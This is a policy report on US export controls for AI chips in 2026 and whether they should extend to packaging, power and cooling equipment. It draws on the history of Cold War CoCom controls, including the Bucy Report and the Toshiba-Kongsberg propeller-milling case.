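# Cold War Controls on Industrial Equipment and the Case for Extending AI Chip Controls to Packaging, Power and Cooling

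## What do export controls on AI computing cover today?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which foreign buyers may receive which goods, software and technical knowledge. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips from China and a number of other countries. It later added high-speed memory and more chipmaking machines, and in November 2026 it restricted how much computing Chinese companies may rent in data centres abroad. An AI chip cannot work until it is connected to its memory, powered and cooled, but sellers can ship much of the equipment for this to China without a licence. Governments have had to decide before whether to control such equipment. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies worked through an informal committee known as CoCom to restrict sales of industrial equipment, as well as weapons, to the Soviet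 bloc.

### Compute and the reasons for governing it

In AI policy, *compute* means the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, including the chips and the data centres that house them. *Compute governance* means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting access to that capacity. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and so hard to withhold. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them, and regulators can count them and add up their speed. A large cluster also draws enough electricity to be noticeable.

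Nvidia, Google and Amazon supplied 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to *Beyond Chips*, an American Action Forum policy brief. The brief also finds that the United States, Europe and Japan create 89 percent of the value in chipmaking equipment.

People want control over compute for different reasons. The United States mainly wants denial, which means keeping a rival's military and AI companies short of computing power. Another aim is to limit dangerous training by anybody, including a government's own companies. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical caps on how many chips can be networked together, and schemes in which several parties must consent before a risky training run starts. A third aim is verification. States that had agreed to limit AI development would want to check on one another, and an international registry of chips would help. Denial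 fails if the rival gets the chips, but verification can succeed even if everybody has them, so long as inspectors know where they went.

Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of controlling compute. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, some dangerous systems need little compute, and restrictions give the target a reason to smuggle or to build its own supply chain.

### From wafer to working cluster

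An accelerator, the kind of chip that does the heavy arithmetic in AI, starts as a disc of silicon called a wafer. A chip factory, or foundry, builds billions of transistors on the wafer by repeatedly projecting patterns of light onto its surface (lithography), laying down thin films (deposition) and removing parts of them (etching). Saws then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. A die that does arithmetic is called a logic die.

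A logic die would spend much of its time waiting for data if it used ordinary memory, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies wired together vertically. Manufacturers make the vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, by etching narrow holes into the silicon, filling them with copper, and grinding down the back of the wafer until the copper shows. Bonding machines then stack the thinned dies.

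The next step is advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one module with very dense connections. Typically, a machine called a die bonder sets the logic die and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin wired slab, then the packager mounts the slab on a base and tests the result. Some foundries do this themselves, while others leave it to specialist firms called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies).

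The finished accelerator goes into a server, commonly with seven others, and the servers go into racks. An Nvidia H200, a widely sold accelerator, can draw about 700 watts, and a server with eight of them about 10 kilowatts. Transformers lower the grid's high voltage, switchgear distributes the current and isolates faults, and batteries supply power until backup generators start. Power supplies in the rack convert the current to the low voltages that chips need. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Fans or liquid-filled metal plates draw the heat off the chips, and pumps and chillers move it out of the building. The South Dakota Legislature's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites a common definition of a "hyperscale" site as one that uses at least 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 American households use.

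Enabling equipment is the machinery needed to make or run a controlled product, as distinct from the product itself. It includes the lithography machines, etchers and die bonders used to make chips, and the transformers, generators and chillers used to run them. If a Chinese packaging firm can't buy a die bonder, it makes fewer chips next year, while the chips already in Chinese data centres keep running. A missing transformer could idle chips that have already arrived. But steelworks and hospitals also buy transformers, almost always for uses unrelated to training AI models.

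### How a US control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the system mainly through *The Commerce Control List*, a catalogue of technical descriptions, each with a code. In the code 3A090, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components; a B in that position marks production and test equipment. Each entry describes the item, usually with numerical thresholds, and gives the reasons for controlling it and the destinations to which each reason applies. An exporter checks whether the product matches an entry, then whether exporting it to the buyer's country requires a licence, then whether an exception applies. A product that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and normally ships without a licence unless the buyer or the use is forbidden.

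Under a list-based control, an exporter who ships a listed item without the required licence has broken the rule whatever the exporter knew, as Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). End-use controls depend instead on what the buyer will do with the item, listed or not, and many of them apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of that use. In July 2025 an exporter settled for $140 million in a case that rested on this wider meaning.

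The Entity List names companies and institutions, and shipping to them without a licence is also a violation, regardless of what the exporter knew. The bureau added 13 Chinese developers of AI chips to the list in October 2023.

Foundries in Asia make most advanced chips, so these controls would have little effect if they covered only American factories. The foreign direct product rules extend US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen such rules, each tied to particular items, countries or companies. The rules are effective because foundries find it extremely hard to make chips above the US thresholds without American tools.

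Officials can approve sales that require an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that forbidden parties don't get remote access.

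### What the controls cover in December 2026

**Chips and servers.** Entry 3A090 measures a chip by its *total processing performance*, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation),

and the 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold. The H200 manages about 990 trillion, so it scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the line.

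A designer could try to get round this by using several small chips instead of one big one. So a second measure, *performance density*, divides TPP by the area of the logic silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls in the top tier if its density is 5.92 or more, which means a logic area of 270 square millimetres or less. A lower tier covers weaker data-centre chips. The entry does not cover chips meant for other uses, such as gaming, if their TPP is below 4,800. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain controlled chips.

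*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, December 2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. It covers HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the licence requirement applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China. The controlled tools include lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres and inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less. Japan and the Netherlands, where major toolmakers are based, have worked with the United States on restrictions of this kind.

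**Foundries and packagers.** Export thresholds depend on the seller knowing what it is selling, but foundries make chips that other companies design. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described how a customer could exploit this. The customer orders a die with a transistor count just below the figure that calls for extra checks, then hires a separate packager to build it into a module that exceeds the limits. In response, the bureau's foundry due diligence rule presumes that any logic chip made on a process of "16/14 nanometers" or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip unless shown otherwise.

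A foundry or packager can rebut the presumption in three ways:

- A designer whom the bureau has approved or authorised attests to the chip's performance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on an approved list makes the same attestation.

The transistor ceiling is higher for chips without HBM, at 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The bureau chose these measures because companies in the supply chain can verify them. A foundry knows its own process and can confirm the transistor count with the packager. Packaging has thus become a checkpoint in US law, but the rule regulates the packager's conduct and does not restrict who may buy packaging machines.

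**Remote access.** The newest control took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import chips could rent time on them at a data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send controlled chips or servers to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the site will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Operators must add up the capacity of linked sites, so splitting a customer's work among networked buildings doesn't avoid the threshold.

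A data centre that bought controlled chips for a permitted purpose needs a licence once it takes on large Chinese customers. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so a court may yet have to consider the scope of the old law. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote use into line with existing controls on physical shipment.

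The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, meaning delivery through false papers, front companies or third countries to a forbidden user or use. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers in places where chip exports need a licence. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced, including its control on the trained weights of AI models.

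### Packaging, power and cooling on the list

The November rule's changes concern chips, data centres, foundries and model weights. For packaging, power and cooling equipment the relevant entries are those in the list's electronics chapter as it stood in August 2026:

| Equipment | Entry | What the entry describes | Reason for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etchers for through-silicon vias | 3B001.c.3, c.4 | Tools that etch deep, even holes at more than 7 micrometres a minute, and tools that expose the vias from the back | National security and regional stability, for Macau and D:5 countries |
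| Wafer-thinning tools | 3B991.b.1.k | Tools for the back of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres | Anti-terrorism only |
| Die bonders | 3B991.b.3 | Bonders that place dies to within 10 micrometres, and some multiple-bond machines | Anti-terrorism only |
| Chip testers | 3B992 | Fast testers for integrated circuits, with an exemption for memory testers | Anti-terrorism only |
| Frequency converters | 3A225 | Output at 600 hertz or more, held to within 0.2% | Nuclear proliferation |
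| Direct-current power supplies | 3A226, 3A227 | High current or high voltage, stable to within 0.1% for eight hours | Nuclear proliferation |
| Spray cooling | 3A003 | Sealed systems that spray a non-conducting liquid onto electronics | National security |
| Cryogenic cooling | 3A904 | Refrigerators that work within a few degrees of absolute zero | National security and regional stability |

Anti-terrorism controls apply to a handful of countries such as North Korea, but not to China. A Chinese company needs a licence to buy a high-end via etcher, but the list lets it buy the bonder, the thinning tool and the tester without one. An end-use rule or the Entity List may still block a particular sale. Some of the entries that don't restrict sales to China also seem dated. The bonder entry gives beam-lead and tape bonders as its examples, and a note in the same entry exempts mask-making equipment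 that was on the market before 1980.

The power entries have little to do with data centres. Nuclear officials care about fast, precise frequency converters because uranium centrifuges need them, whereas the grid runs at 50 or 60 hertz. A big data-centre power unit could exceed the 100 volts and 500 amperes in 3A226, but it does not need to keep its output stable to within a tenth of a percent for eight hours. The chapter covers electric transformers, fans and heat sinks only if they are specially designed for military electronics, and it has no entry for switchgear or backup batteries. Most AI servers do not use the spray cooling systems on the list, and the cryogenic entry suits quantum computers. The chapter does not mention chillers or liquid-cooled plates.

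US regulators also treat power and cooling as evidence about the buyer. In May 2025 guidance, summarised by Morgan Lewis, the bureau told chip sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre cannot affirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered. The guidance also singles out sites of 10 megawatts or more for additional scrutiny. That figure now looks high, because about 760 H200s in their servers draw only about one megawatt, so a customer could pass the November rule's threshold at a site a tenth of that size.

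Congress is considering bills on chip tracking and chipmaking tools. These bills leave open whether the United States and its allies should extend their controls from AI chips to the equipment that packages, powers and cools them, and if so, to which machines. The American Action Forum concludes from CoCom's record that controls delayed the acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. If that is right, a control on a die bonder, a transformer or a chiller has to be judged by how much delay it would cause and how much it would burden the countries that impose it.

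## How did CoCom decide which industrial equipment to control?

The member governments of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, negotiated over technical descriptions of machines, item by item, and added an item to the common list only if all of them agreed. Their idea of what was strategic changed a great deal over four decades. In 1952 they were withholding electric generators, air-conditioning units and railway rails from China. By 1988 the list no longer included the generators, but it did include the machines that attach chips to their packages.

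### An agreement without a treaty

The United States, Britain and France discussed a common embargo soon after the Second World War, and by 1948 the US government was enlisting other West European countries. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, traced the urgency to events in 1948 and 1949, including the Berlin crisis, the first Soviet atomic bomb and the founding of the People's Republic of China. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953.

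CoCom was not based on a treaty. The CIA's *COCOM*, an unclassified briefing note, describes it as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever written the agreement down. Secrecy helped it survive. West German officials told the CIA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because the French would refuse to acknowledge it in public and parliaments would have to debate the embargo. So diplomats and technical specialists met in continuous session in Paris and published nothing.

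Since CoCom could not oblige a member to do anything, its decisions had to be unanimous. Each government carried them out under its own laws and punished its own firms. When Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied propeller-milling machines to the Soviet Union, for example, Japan and Norway were responsible for prosecuting them. A government that failed to win approval for a sale in Paris could also invoke its national interest and export anyway. A State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years, but governments sometimes kept awkward sales off the agenda, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

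In CoCom's early years, the United States had leverage over other members through its aid. Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid in 1949, when its total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, Washington was supposed to cut off aid to any country that exported embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. It never did so, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom survived the loss of this leverage partly because members had found the controls useful themselves. The Japanese government, for example, could cite the list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it for ships or aircraft.

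Switzerland and Sweden made a number of the listed products but valued their neutrality and never joined CoCom. They cooperated informally and not always predictably, which mattered later when Congress had to decide how to treat goods that the Soviet Union could buy elsewhere.

### The lists at their longest

CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members seldom disputed the control of weapons or reactors. The industrial list took up most of their time, because it held *dual-use* goods, meaning civilian products with military potential, such as jet engines and computers. Its embargoed items fell into ten groups:

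1. metalworking machinery
2. chemical and petroleum equipment
3. electrical and power-generating equipment
4. general industrial equipment
5. transportation equipment
6. electronic and precision instruments
7. metals and minerals
8. chemicals
9. petroleum products
10. rubber

The industrial list also had three levels of control. Members agreed not to sell anything on International List I without CoCom's permission. They could sell goods on List II up to a fixed quantity. They could sell goods on List III freely, as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

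Drafters could divide one kind of machine among all three grades by size. *Comparison of Selected Items in Japanese Export Control List* (1952), a secret paper that compared Japan's controls with CoCom's list for China, has three items for industrial presses. Item 1072 covered presses of more than 1,000 tons, item 2072 those between 500 and 1,000 tons, and item 3072 all smaller ones. The first digit seems to correspond to the International List. The heaviest presses can shape large aircraft parts, while small ones stamp out household goods, so drafters used tonnage as a measure of military importance.

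China faced stricter controls. The United Nations called for an embargo in May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, and Britain drew up a list that July. According to *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)*, a US government inventory, the British list covered all of Lists I and II, most of List III and 35 further categories, and the other CoCom countries generally accepted it. A separate China Committee, known as ChinCom, ran these controls. ChinCom's *Draft Reorganized China Special List* (1953) gives the goods that members had agreed to withhold from China and North Korea in addition to everything on Lists I to III.

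The many overlapping lists were hard to administer. The Joint Operating Committee's *Consolidation of International China Embargo List (ICEL)* (1954) mentions the trouble of using "numerous uncoordinated but inter-related lists to accomplish a single purpose". After the merger, officials needed an *Index to International China Embargo List* to match items on the old lists to their numbers on the new one. ChinCom's stricter treatment of China, the "China differential", lasted until 1957.

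According to the 1952 comparison, the China controls extended well into power and cooling equipment. Item 2265 covered generators, motors and converters of 500 horsepower or 500 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 500 kilowatts) and above, and the engines that drove them. Item 3255 added electric generating sets of any size. Item 1256 covered diesel engines of more than 800 horsepower running at 400 revolutions a minute or faster, and some smaller ones. Data centres today commonly install backup generators of two megawatts or more, whose engines are several times more powerful than these thresholds. A British supplement also covered transformers, transmission and distribution gear, and substations.

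The controls also covered cooling equipment. Item 1375 listed packaged air-conditioning units, except window-mounted ones, and item 2110 listed tubular heat exchangers for industrial processes. Compressors, blowers and pumps had entries with limits on pressure, speed or flow. Item 1375's number suggests that it was also on List I, which would mean the embargo on the Soviet bloc covered it, but the comparison deals only with China.

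These entries are CoCom's closest equivalent to a control on data-centre infrastructure. They were part of an attempt to hold back a whole economy during a war. US officials' working test was whether a good would add significantly to the bloc's power to make war, and in 1952 a substation, a locomotive or an off-road truck could meet it. Officials drafting control lists did not have to show that a particular transformer would serve a particular weapon. Japan's own list, which the paper compares with CoCom's, even covered firewood, telephone poles and pyrethrum flowers, a source of insecticide.

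### Reviews and exceptions

The long list did not survive the Korean War. CoCom published no totals, but the political scientists Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated them from national lists and interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted the results:

| Date | Items on the embargo list | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | none |
| November 1951 | 270 | +184 |
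| January 1952 | 285 | +15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| September 1972 | 151 | −10 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −2 |

The reviews of 1954 and 1958 each removed about a third of the items. The agency attributed the cuts to the end of the fighting in Korea, better relations with Moscow and pressure from European members who wanted to trade. From the mid-1960s the number of items hardly changed. The US administration told Congress in 1978 that reviews now added and deleted a few items and mostly updated the technical descriptions. The list could still change a good deal, though, since a single item might grow from one line to several pages.

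CoCom members submitted proposals at least four months before a review, and any member could reply with a counterproposal. Members then worked through two rounds of drafts, and an agreed revision took effect after 60 days. In Washington, groups of technical specialists prepared the US position on each item. They compared how well the United States, its allies, the neutral countries and the Communist countries could make the item, and how easily a buyer could substitute something else. They also considered its civilian and military uses, how fast the technology was changing, and whether an engineer could work out the design by taking the product apart. The groups tended to disperse between reviews, so the next review started slowly.

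Between reviews, the pressure to trade found an outlet in *exceptions*. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government, which took the request to Paris, where representatives voted every week. The total value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. US consumer prices rose by only about 80 percent in that decade, so most of the growth was real. The agency's tables give the outcome of each request for four years:

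| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending | Value approved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 | 119 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 | 185 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 137 | 162 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 220 | 214 |

The number of requests fell sharply in 1976, when a revised list came into use, perhaps because firms no longer needed permission for some common goods. The average value of an approved sale more than doubled between 1975 and 1977. Computers made up well over half of the value of approved sales in 1977, and the United States, which led the world in computers, submitted around two-fifths of all requests.

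CoCom approved at least 96 percent of the requests it decided in each of these years. Firms had little reason to apply for sales that their own governments would not support, so the hardest cases may never have reached CoCom, and the approval rate may make the embargo look weaker than it was. CoCom refused no American request in the four years, while the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. French officials complained that members blocked sales of products their own industries did not yet have, then changed their minds once those industries had caught up. The figures don't prove that charge, but they help explain why an ally might have believed it.

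The process was also slow. A member was supposed to answer a request within 18 days unless it got an extension, and the United States broke this rule more often than any other member. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, looked at 76 requests sent to Washington in 1977 and found that some US export officials did not know there were deadlines.

### The Bucy Report

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a group of industrialists and officials which exports it should worry about most. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, chaired the group, and its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy Report. Subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, and Gordon Moore of Intel served on the last of these. They all concluded that the greatest danger was the transfer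 of design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things".

The task force reasoned that a finished product gives its buyer little beyond its use, and that taking a product apart rarely teaches an engineer how to make it. But know-how lets the buyer make many products and improve on them, and no government can take it back. The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Complete, ready-to-run factories and licences that included extensive teaching came at the top, and trade exhibits came at the bottom. Manufacturing equipment ranked sixth if the seller supplied know-how with it and eleventh if not.

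One exception was what the task force called *keystone equipment*, meaning a machine that completes a production line and allows the owner to use the line fully. Suppose a factory needs twenty machines to make a strategic product, and nineteen of them are ordinary tools with many other uses. Export officials can allow sales of the nineteen and control only the twentieth. A keystone machine doesn't give its owner design knowledge, but for a country that already has the engineers it may be "the only means of rapid product proliferation". Critics later made much the same argument about American grinders that the Soviet Union had bought to make miniature bearings. The task force observed that computer-controlled machines for processing, inspection and testing were often keystones, because they combined high output with precision and could switch from one product to another.

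The group thought controls could preserve a lead for a time but not permanently, so officials had to ask how much time each refusal would gain. If both countries were improving the same technology by small steps, the laggard would catch up anyway, and the United States could approve an export once the gap had become small. A *revolutionary* advance, by contrast, was a jump to a new method that the other side might not reach by small steps for years. A country that still made vacuum tubes, for example, would have gained far more from a transistor plant than from a better tube plant. The group wanted the United States to withhold every key element of such an advance from the Communist countries.

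Licensing officers often relied on the buyer's statement that a machine would serve civilian purposes. The task force considered such statements meaningless for know-how and warned against relying on them to keep manufacturing equipment out of military work. It asked officials to judge a product by its *intrinsic utility*, meaning what it could do no matter who used it.

The Defense Science Board report described the US list as "still too long". The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence requests a day, of which 20 to 25 concerned Communist countries, and it seemed to give a routine product sale as much attention as the transfer of a whole process. The group proposed clearing most product sales quickly and using the time saved to review the few dangerous ones, accepting that some harmful technology would get through as a result.

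These conclusions warrant caution. Executives from companies such as Boeing, Hewlett-Packard and General Electric filled most of the places on the subcommittees, and those companies wanted to sell products abroad while keeping their methods to themselves. The group admitted that its ranking of transfer methods was arbitrary. Know-how is also much harder to stop at a border than a machine is, and some CoCom members had no legal power to control technical data. Still, unlike CoCom's ten groups, the keystone criterion gave officials a reason to control one machine in a production line and leave the rest alone.

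### The critical technologies list and foreign availability

Congress took up the scheme in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which instructed the Secretary of Defense to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List. The list was to give primary emphasis to the Bucy group's categories of know-how, keystone equipment and goods that come with sophisticated operating knowledge. It was to contain only things that the Soviet bloc did not have and could not get elsewhere, and whose export would permit a significant advance in a military system. It was also supposed to be specific enough for a licensing officer to use.

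The Bucy group had expected further study to identify a few critical products. The Pentagon instead produced a classified document that ran to hundreds of pages and touched on most branches of advanced industry. Officials came to use it more as a reference work and a source of proposals for CoCom than as a guide to individual licences. Incentives probably explain much of its breadth, since defense specialists could expect blame for leaving a technology out, while exporters bore the cost when one was included needlessly. The Bucy group had offered a principle for choosing technologies, but neither it nor Congress limited how many the Pentagon could choose.

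*Foreign availability* was a reason not to control an item. It means that the target can buy a comparable item from a country outside the controls, so a refusal loses the exporter a sale and has almost no effect on the target. The argument was older than the statute. *East-West Strategic Trade Controls*, an undated paper written for the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports a British proposal to drop some items from the atomic energy list. The paper concedes that an embargo on certain instruments would probably not work, because they had limited value for making fissionable material and the Soviet bloc already had a supply of them. By the 1970s US officials were also considering availability outside CoCom when they judged exception requests.

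The 1979 Act made this consideration a ground for lifting a control. The Secretary of Commerce had to assess whether the controlled countries could in fact get an item from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality to make a US licence requirement ineffective. If they could, the Secretary had to remove the requirement unless the President decided that doing so would harm national security. In that case the government had to negotiate with the supplying countries to end the supply. Amendments in 1985 set a time limit on those talks and created an office in the Commerce Department to assess foreign availability.

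A machine can meet the keystone criterion and still fail this test if a Swiss firm sells a comparable one. The result then depends largely on what counts as "comparable". A foreign machine with the same rated accuracy may break down more often or come without spare parts, and the Commerce and Defense departments cared about such differences for different reasons.

### What the list covered in 1988

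Hong Kong, then under British rule, wrote CoCom's industrial item numbers into its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988), which made public what CoCom kept secret. HK Historical Laws, an online archive, reproduces the text. One entry, item 1355, grew from four words in 1952, "Radio valve manufacturing machinery", to about five pages by 1988, when it covered equipment for making and testing semiconductors, from the purification of silicon to the finished package. Some of its limits follow. Where a row gives several, meeting any one of them was enough to bring a machine under the embargo.

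| Stage | Equipment | Where the embargo began |
|---|---|---|
| Growing silicon crystals | Crystal pullers | Crystals wider than 76.2 millimetres (3 inches), among other criteria |
| Lithography | Machines that align and expose wafers | Patterns smaller than 5 micrometres, alignment finer than 1 micrometre, or automatic alignment, among other criteria |
| Clean air | Filters | 10 or fewer particles of at least 0.3 micrometres per cubic foot of air |
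| Die bonding | Computer-controlled machines that mount chips | Placement finer than 50 micrometres, or steps finer than 6.4 micrometres |
| Wire bonding | Computer-controlled machines that make bonds one after another | No numerical limit |
| Sealing | Machines that close certain ceramic packages | One package a minute or more |
| Testing | Computer-controlled testers for integrated circuits | Test patterns faster than 2 megahertz, or packages with more than 24 terminals, among other criteria |

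On pattern size alone, CoCom's lithography limit allowed the Soviet bloc to buy equipment more than a decade behind the best. Intel had made its 8080 processor in 1974 with features of about 6 micrometres, and by the mid-1980s leading factories had reached 1.5 micrometres or less. The other criteria made the entry stricter, because even an old-fashioned machine was embargoed if it had automatic alignment.

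HK Historical Laws lists "Equipment for the assembly of integrated circuits" as a separate sub-item, at the same level as lithography and testing. Besides the machines in the table, the sub-item covered those that make several bonds in one operation, such as beam-lead and tape bonders. CoCom therefore controlled packaging tools as a full category of semiconductor equipment, and it embargoed them at much lower levels of precision than lithography machines.

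Item 1355 repeatedly uses the phrase "stored-programme controlled", meaning that a processor runs the machine from stored instructions. An ordinary wire bonder and a computer-controlled one might do the same job, but the list singled out the second for its automation. This is consistent with the Bucy group's remark about computer-controlled equipment, although the regulations do not record where the drafters got the idea.

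Item 1355 also covered air filters for chip factories, according to HK Historical Laws. The entry used a numerical threshold to separate strategic filters from ordinary ones, since hospitals and offices also filter their air but seldom need it that clean. Elsewhere the drafters relied on exemptions. General-purpose spot welders were exempt from the bonding control, and testers built only for home-entertainment electronics were also exempt, with some conditions.

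By then the power group had shrunk to three items. Item 1203 covered electric furnaces for melting and heating metals at very high temperatures. Item 1205 covered batteries, fuel cells, solar cells and radioactive power sources, and item 1206 covered electric arc devices such as plasma torches. The group no longer covered generators, transformers and substations, as it had in 1952. The remaining equipment had obvious uses in weapons, submarines or satellites, though the drafters exempted lithium batteries for watches and pacemakers.

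The battery entry also shows how a numerical limit can become outdated. It covered rechargeable lithium batteries that stored 55 watt-hours or more per kilogram, a high figure at the time. Lithium cells now commonly store more than twice as much, and data centres buy them in large quantities for backup power. If governments had kept the 1988 limit, it would now cover a large share of ordinary commerce.

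Neither the power group nor item 1355 covered equipment for cooling a building or a computer. The most similar entry nearby, item 1129, covered cryopumps, which use surfaces colder than −200°C to create a vacuum. An undated index in the CIA's files also assigns tubular heat exchangers and several fluorinated hydrocarbons of the kind used in refrigerators to the atomic energy list, probably because uranium enrichment plants needed them. After the broad China embargo, the cooling equipment that CoCom is known to have listed served some other strategic process.

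CoCom stopped functioning on 31 March 1994, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. Its members kept the list as it then stood until a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was ready. Some of the old wording seems to have lasted much longer, since today's US entry for die bonders names beam-lead and tape bonders, which were already in item 1355 in 1988.

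## How did controlled machines still reach the Soviet Union?

Many controlled machines got through because Western firms and middlemen lied about what they were selling or who was buying it. Export officials mostly checked documents, so a false description often got a machine past them. Each CoCom member was responsible for its own enforcement, and some had few inspectors and weak laws.

Three cases from the 1970s and 1980s show how companies and traders evaded the controls. Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped propeller-milling machines directly to Leningrad under a false description. Werner Bruchhausen, a West German trader, sent American electronics through a chain of front companies. Richard Mueller, another West German, bought a set of powerful American computers for Moscow, but customs officers seized much of the equipment on the way.

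### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The blades of a large propeller are twisted, so a machine that cuts them accurately has to tilt its cutter while moving it. Engineers call each independent movement an axis, and cutting a twisted surface usually requires five at once. CoCom's rules in 1982 and 1983 allowed sales of numerical controls, the computers that steer these movements, to the Soviet bloc only if they steered no more than two axes at a time (Wicken, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a 1988 study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies).

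In late 1979 or early 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade organisation, asked a small Japanese trading firm called Wako Koeki to find a maker of propeller-milling machines. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Export officials were already watching Wako Koeki over its trade with Vietnam, so the large trading house C. Itoh took over the formal side of the deal. The Soviet negotiators wanted the numerical controls to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. They told both suppliers that they expected better equipment than CoCom allowed, and both agreed to supply it.

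Toshiba Machine sold four MBP-110 machines for about $17 million. Each stood two storeys high, could cut propellers up to 11 metres across and moved on nine axes at once. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, counts five contracts in all. Two included a finder's fee for Wako Koeki, and others covered service and spare parts.

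Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg exported the equipment under false descriptions. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which licensed exports, that it was shipping a two-axis machine called the TDP 70/110 to an electric power utility in Leningrad. No such model appeared in the company's sales brochures, but no MITI inspector questioned the application. A Japanese newspaper later alleged that a MITI memo had explained to the company how to get around the CoCom rules. Kongsberg declared a two-axis version of its NC 2000 controller that it made specially for East European customers, but supplied a nine-axis version. Neither country's customs service was equipped to inspect such goods physically, Wicken writes, so the machines left Japan under their false name in 1983 and the first half of 1984.

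Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, and Soviet engineers went to Japan four times to check how they performed. Kongsberg also trained the operators. This help probably mattered a good deal, since the Bucy group had judged that manufacturing equipment transferred technology more effectively when know-how came with it.

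Toshiba Machine agreed to another such sale before the first order was complete. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the company agreed in April 1983 to sell four five-axis propeller machines for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines. All four were running in Leningrad by late 1984.

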